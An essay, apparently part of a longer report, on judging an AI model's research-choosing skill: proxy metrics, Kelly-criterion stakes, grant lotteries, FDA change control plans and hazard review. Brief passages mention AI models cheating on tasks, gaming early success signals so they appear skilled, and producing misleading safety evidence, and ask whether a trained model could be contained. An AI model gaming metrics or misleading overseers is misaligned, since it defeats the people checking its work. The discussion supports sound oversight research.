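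Early citation counts can favour one kind of work over another. Morris and colleagues cite a study of statistical methods in health research that found a paper introducing a new technique took four to six years to reach 25 citations, while an article explaining a technique could collect 500 over the same period. A model trained to predict citations might therefore learn to rate good explanations of known methods above new methods.

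Even an unbiased early sign can make skill harder to detect. Suppose the institute can check each project after one year, and the check flags 80% of the projects that will eventually succeed but also 20% of those that will fail. It would flag 23% of an ordinary chooser's projects and 26% of the projects of a chooser twice as good. That is a difference of three percentage points, compared with five in their final success rates, and most of the flagged projects will fail. The table shows how long it would take to tell the two choosers apart, including the wait for the last results.

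| What the funder scores | Projects needed | Time at 10 projects a year | Time at 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, after eight years | about 185 | 27 years | 9 years |
| Early sign that flags 20% of failures | about 1,580 | 159 years | 9 years |
| Early sign that flags 2% of failures | about 330 | 34 years | under 3 years |

A foundation that makes 200 grants a year would gain a lot from an accurate early sign. The institute would do better to wait for the final outcomes, because it runs too few projects to make up for the sign's errors. The table also assumes that both choosers' failures are equally likely to cause false alarms. A model trained on the early sign could learn to pick projects that look good after a year but fail later, so it would appear skilled when it wasn't.

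AI researchers often use a small experiment as a proxy for a large one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested this practice with 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal values during training. The best alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, had a modest speed advantage that shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times AdamW's speed at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings often changed during a training run, so a researcher who stopped early might have chosen the wrong optimizer.

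A method whose benefit shrinks at larger scale is sometimes still worth keeping. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested starting training from smaller internal values. This reduced prediction error by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Anyone who looked only at these scores would probably have dropped the idea. The researchers found that two features of the model's design were suppressing the benefit, which returned when they removed both.

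The laboratory's revived training method may have a hidden obstacle of this kind. If so, the project could fail because nobody knew what to fix, even if the model was right to rank the method first.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers more hope for small trials. It reports that patterns seen in large training runs also appear in tiny ones if researchers tune the settings carefully, and that larger models are much less sensitive to those settings. But it warns that small errors can grow when researchers use these patterns to make numerical predictions about larger models. A laboratory could use a small trial to check whether a method behaves as expected, but should be more cautious about predicting how much the method will help at full scale.

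### Research without a test

Some research questions have no good proxy. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers this problem in *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He divides research by how people can evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up research** has a clear measure that either improves or doesn't, such as a model's error in predicting text.
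- **Normal science** requires more judgment, for example about whether an experiment was well designed, but people can test a hypothesis against data and make new predictions. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because people have reliable ways to check it.
- **Conceptual research** leaves people with little to do except think and argue. Examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates.

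This definition of conceptual research depends on the available test, not the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because people could test its predictions.

Alignment researchers can try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on tasks, run experiments to find out why it cheats, or argue about which future dangers deserve attention. Whoever chooses the research can build a track record quickly on lowering the cheating rate and more slowly on the experiments. For the argument about future dangers, a laboratory may have only other experts' agreement to judge by when it has to decide. Carlsmith observes that philosophers often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about the answers, so someone could have an excellent reputation among them and still often be wrong.

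Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research also lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes. Developers who want a more capable model can train one, measure it on a benchmark, change something and try again. But they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Researchers in other sciences have made serious errors of judgment too, but later experiments often corrected those errors. In alignment research, an error might become apparent only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

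A chooser's record in alignment research is hard to interpret. If the chooser recommends work that produces reassuring evidence about a new model, the project will look successful whether the evidence is sound or misleading. Several such projects can mislead in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share one mistaken assumption.

The argument is strongest for models powerful enough to cause irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models write out their plans. Developers can therefore learn from mistakes now, while the mistakes are still survivable, though the lessons may not apply to more powerful models.

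Carlsmith is somewhat more optimistic. He thinks ordinary experiments may be enough to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that those systems could then help with the conceptual work. But he acknowledges that someone would still have to combine the experimental results into an overall judgment of the risk, and that this judgment is partly conceptual.

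### Starting with quick results

Much AI research produces results within days, which is the best reply to worries about delay. A laboratory that ran 20 experiments at a time, each lasting three days, could score 195 choices in about a month, before the model's developer replaced it. Anthropic researchers think automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the main difficulty is now designing good tests.

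Some laboratory science is also fast enough. Air Street Press describes a robot chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each set of results to choose the next experiments. It found mixtures of light-activated catalysts that were six times as active as those it started with. People had chosen the goal, though, as in most tests of AI systems.

A laboratory could test whether a model's skill extends to choices that take longer to resolve by comparing it with the staff on choices that take a day, a week, a month and six months. If the model's hit rate were 15 percentage points above the staff's on every kind of choice, that would be some reason to expect it to do better on a year-long project too. If its lead fell from 15 points on one-day choices to 10, 5 and then 0 on the longer ones, a strong overall record would be a poor reason to follow it on a year-long project.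 The laboratory would have the fewest results for the six-month choices, which are the most relevant, so it might have to pool them with other laboratories' results.

Air Street Press proposes testing whether research taste carries over between laboratories and fields by having models and experts rank the same options at important decisions in live projects. If records from one laboratory helped a model choose well only there, the model would have learned something useful about that laboratory but not a general skill.

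Completed projects could allow longer tests without waiting years for results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system the notes and code from research that finished after the system's training data ends, and seeing how well it continues the work. For a recent model, this would cover only a short period. Testing choices whose results took eight years to appear would require a model trained only on older data, as in Clymer's proposed test.

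Conceptual research is the hardest to include. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and checking whether people who had missed them can find them with an AI system's help. This would provide quick scores in a field that has few. But somebody has to understand a mistake to plant it, so the test can't show whether the system would catch one that no expert has noticed.

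## How much should be delegated on the strength of a record alone?

Even if a model's track record is too short to show whether it chooses better than people do, it can justify letting the model make some of the choices. A foundation could give a model control of 5% of its grants this year and raise the share to 20% if the results are good. The Kelly criterion, a formula gamblers use to decide how much to bet given their chance of winning, is a useful starting point for setting the share.

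### The Kelly criterion

John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published the formula in 1956. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly at even odds, so that each bet either gains or loses the amount staked, and wins with probability *p*. If the gambler always stakes a share *f* of their money, it grows at an average rate per bet of

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when

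*f* = 2*p* − 1.

Someone who is right 60% of the time should stake 20% of their money, and someone who is right half the time should stake nothing.

The *Kelly criterion* assumes that the gambler knows *p*, but a record gives only an estimate. Suppose a model has been right on 60 of its first 100 two-way choices. Taken at face value, that suggests a stake of 20%. But a chooser with a good record has usually had some luck, so the gambler should pull the estimate towards the base rate, which is what an ordinary chooser would achieve. If earlier experience with such models is worth another 100 choices at 50%, the estimate becomes (60 + 50)/200, or 55%, and the stake falls to 10%. With the same earlier experience, a longer record at the same hit rate justifies a larger stake:

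| Record | Adjusted estimate | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 50.9% | 2% |
| 60 of 100 | 55% | 10% |
| 180 of 300 | 57.5% | 15% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 59.1% | 18% |

The adjustment matters because staking too much costs more than staking too little. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) considers a gambler whose true chance of winning is slightly above one half, at 0.5 + *δ*, but who believes it is 0.5 + *d* and stakes 2*d*. The growth rate is then roughly

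2*δ*² − 2(*d* − *δ*)².

A gambler who uses the Kelly formula but thinks the edge is twice its real size gets no growth. If the model's true hit rate is 55%, a 10% stake earns about 0.5% per bet and a 20% stake earns nothing, even though every bet is favourable. If the true rate is 60%, the 10% stake still earns three-quarters of the best possible growth. Many gamblers therefore stake half of what the formula recommends. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, got the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the estimated probabilities and bet much less than the standard formula would.

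Research differs from gambling in ways that make the exact percentages unreliable. Projects often can't be divided, and a tenth of the money for a particle detector may produce no discovery at all. The payoffs are also unknown. If a success earns *b* times the stake, the formula becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. A model with a 30% hit rate should then get 12.5% of the budget if successes earn four times the stake, and nothing if they earn twice the stake. Few funders could say which payoff is more realistic. The formula also considers only the gambler's own losses, while some research can harm people who had no part in the decision.

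The formula can also be too cautious. A gambler who loses has less to bet next time, but a foundation with a steady income can replace the money lost on a failed grant the next year. So the formula is better for judging how trust should grow with evidence than for setting a budget.

### Dividing a budget at random

A funder can collect better evidence even if the model gives no reasons. The easiest way is to record and score forecasts from both the model and the experts, which takes a few minutes per project, plus some effort to define success. But this covers only the projects the funder runs.

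A funder could learn more by randomizing part of its grantmaking. Suppose a foundation makes 200 grants a year and sets aside 60 of them. It could randomly split the acceptable proposals into three groups. The model would choose 20 from the first group, the expert panel would choose 20 from the second, and the foundation would draw 20 from the third at random. As in a clinical trial, a lasting difference in results would then be due to how the proposals were chosen. The random grants would also show the base rate, which the foundation needs to adjust the model's record.

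The foundation could reuse the random grants to test later models. If a new model would fund one proposal in five, 100 random grants should include about 20 that it would have chosen, and the foundation would already know how they turned out. The foundation would have to keep those results out of the models' training data.

If random grants succeed 50% of the time and the panel's succeed 60% of the time, awarding 20 grants a year at random means about two fewer successes each year. The bigger drawback is time, because comparing the two takes 390 projects from each chooser, which would take nearly 20 years at this pace.

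Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, considered a similar trial for a large British health research programme, which would compare how much patients benefited from projects chosen by a committee and by lottery. Detecting a moderate difference would take 264 funded projects from 1,320 applications. Allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive around year 17. Apart from the grants, which the funder would be giving out anyway, the trial might cost only about £1 million.

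They suggest that funders pool their trials, or run "shadow experiments", in which a funder records what another method would have chosen but doesn't act on it. A foundation could do this with a model almost for free. The foundation would learn how often the model disagrees with the panel and whether it favours famous universities, but not how the projects that only the model chose would have turned out.

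### What funding lotteries have found

Several funders already choose some proposals by lottery. Most of them draw at random from all the proposals that pass a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders using lotteries. These *partial lotteries* are mainly meant to make funding fairer and save reviewers' time, but they also create the kind of comparison needed to test how well choosers choose.

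The New Zealand lottery began in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 winners and losers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so winning might have reduced their output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The study measured the effect of funding rather than who chose well, but it shows how little we can learn from a small lottery even after a decade.

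The British Academy has learned more from its grant lottery about who applies than about the research it funds. Applications for its small grants rose by about 70% after the lottery began in 2022, and the share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%. In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the academy's vice president, Margot Finn, says three years was too short to judge the research, since each grant can last two years. The trial now runs to 2028.

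Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, which supports unusually risky research, has had the most thorough evaluation. Reviewers judge anonymous proposals, a jury may fund the best outright, and a lottery chooses among others that the jury considers worth funding. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that citation counts varied more among funded projects than among ordinary grants. They also report that applicants' past citations mattered less and signs of novelty mattered more under the lottery.

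The finding about novelty is hard to interpret. A fair draw gives every proposal in the pool the same odds, so if the drawn proposals were more novel than the rest, that was probably chance. A lottery can still stop a jury from selecting against novelty, which would be a benefit. The evaluators call the evidence only indicative because few proposals reached the draw.

About a fifth of the grant holders said their original approach had failed. That seems low for a programme that tells applicants to have the courage to fail, perhaps because people are reluctant to call their own project a failure.

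Lotteries with a sharp threshold have a technical weakness too. In real data from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose letting the chance rise steadily with the score:

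chance of selection = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1.

The funder chooses *w*, which determines how much scores matter, and then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With four proposals and two awards, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

A foundation could use a model's forecasts as the scores and increase *w* as the model's record improves. Because it would know each proposal's chance of selection, it could correct for the model's influence on which projects ran. For example, it would count a project selected at a 20% chance five times. It would need to give every acceptable proposal at least a small chance, because it would learn nothing about proposals that had none.

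### Running rejected projects

A funder that can't afford a full trial could fund a few projects that its experts rejected. This would partly fill the gap in its records, though these projects would take the place of some the experts preferred. The most informative ones are those the model ranks highly, because projects that both the model and the experts would fund can't show which of them chooses better.

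Some funders already let one reviewer overrule the others. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a "golden ticket" that can guarantee funding for a single proposal, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the idea. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, those with the highest average scores would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Papers with one such reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random.

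A model that ranks first what every expert ranks last is much like a lone enthusiastic reviewer. Wang's results suggest that such enthusiasm deserves little weight by itself. But the conference gave reviewers a new alias for every paper, so Wang couldn't tell whether any of them had been right in the past. A lone supporter with a good record may still be worth following. The study also covers finished papers, and Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the eligible rejections.

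There is less evidence about rejected projects, because someone has to fund them before they can produce results. Wang describes a US heart research institute that received extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. It funded 165 projects that its ranking would normally have excluded, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. The two groups did not differ significantly in citation impact per dollar. The institute hadn't picked the 165 at random, so they may have been the best of the rejected proposals. Even so, the result suggests running a few rejected projects needn't waste much money.

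### Retesting a model after each update

A model may change long before any of these comparisons is finished. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the same problem in medical devices with a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests needs a new submission.

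A recent example is Fibresolve, an AI system that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared its second version with the first on the same 300 patients. The plan required the second version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse. The second version detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the first, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on only about ten patients, so most of the first version's record still applied. But a 10-point allowance is generous for a tool that misses more than half of cases. If the company keeps testing new versions on the same patients, one may eventually pass because it happens to suit those patients.

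Change control plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. In August 2026, an international forum of regulators finalised principles for adopting them elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate devices based on generative AI, the kind of model most likely to advise a laboratory. It published a discussion paper on the subject, also in August 2026, and received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

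A foundation could write a similar plan for its model. It would decide in advance which changes were acceptable, which proposals both versions must judge, and how much worse the new version could perform. It could also give the new version a smaller budget at first. If it counted each of the old version's 100 results as half a result, the adjusted estimate would fall from 55% to about 53%, and the stake from 10% to about 7%. The main drawback is delay, since the foundation would sometimes hold back a better update.

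### What the laboratory could do

Suppose the laboratory's model and its staff have disagreed about 100 small experiments, and the model was right about 60 of them. The adjusted stake is then 10% of the year's compute. That is too little to run the revived method at full scale but enough for a small trial, which would delay the main project by about five weeks.

The trial would change how much weight the laboratory must give the model's estimates before funding the revived method over the staff's favourite. The staff put the favourite's chance of success at 40%, while the model's estimate is 30%. Suppose the trial passes 80% of methods that would work at full scale and 30% of those that wouldn't.

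| Trial result | Staff's estimate | Model's estimate | Weight on the model needed to fund the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 10% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Pass | 23% | 86% | 0.23 |
| Fail | 3% | 40% | 0.79 |

A weight of 0.23 is much easier to defend when the model has been only modestly better than the staff, especially if few of its past successes involved abandoned methods. After a failed trial, the laboratory should run its staff's favourite unless it trusts the model far more than this record warrants.

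Even after a successful trial, the laboratory would be committing most of a year's compute. It could limit its loss, as trading funds do with their positions, by stopping after three months if the results are below a level set beforehand. This would sometimes end a project that was about to succeed. The Austrian programme similarly caps each grant at €175,000 and two years. It also doesn't fund doctoral students, whose careers could suffer most from a failure.

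The laboratory could also let the model choose some of its small experiments, let the staff choose some, select others at random, and record every forecast. After a few months it should know whether the model chooses small experiments better than the staff or random selection, but not how far that skill extends to large projects.

### Cost, competition and dangerous discoveries

A trial that takes 17 years is useless for judging a model that its developer will replace in five months. This is a serious problem for medicine and basic science, and pooling results between funders would reduce it but not solve it. But recording forecasts and limiting losses don't require a full trial and help from the first day. A funder that can't afford to test a model can also give it a smaller budget.

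Competition may be harder to deal with. A company that hands its whole research budget to a model avoids the cost of testing, and it will move faster than its rivals if the model is as good as it looks. If many companies do this, a few will probably succeed through luck, and their success will make caution look foolish. The FDA can require tests because manufacturers need its permission to sell a device, but a company generally needs nobody's permission to follow its own model's advice. Change control plans suggest one way to encourage testing, since they offer manufacturers quicker updates in return. Public funders face less commercial pressure, so they could run the comparisons first and publish the results.

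A spending cap also doesn't limit the harm from a project's discoveries. Anthropic's April experiment with automated researchers used only about $18,000 of compute, and a project that cheap could find a dangerous method as easily as a useful one. A clean record can't replace a check for danger either, because by the rule of three, even 300 harmless picks are consistent with a disaster rate of 1%. So reviewers should check hazardous topics separately before even a small trial, though this takes time and will sometimes block safe work. For the revived training method, they would need to ask what the resulting model might be able to do and whether the laboratory could contain it during the trial.
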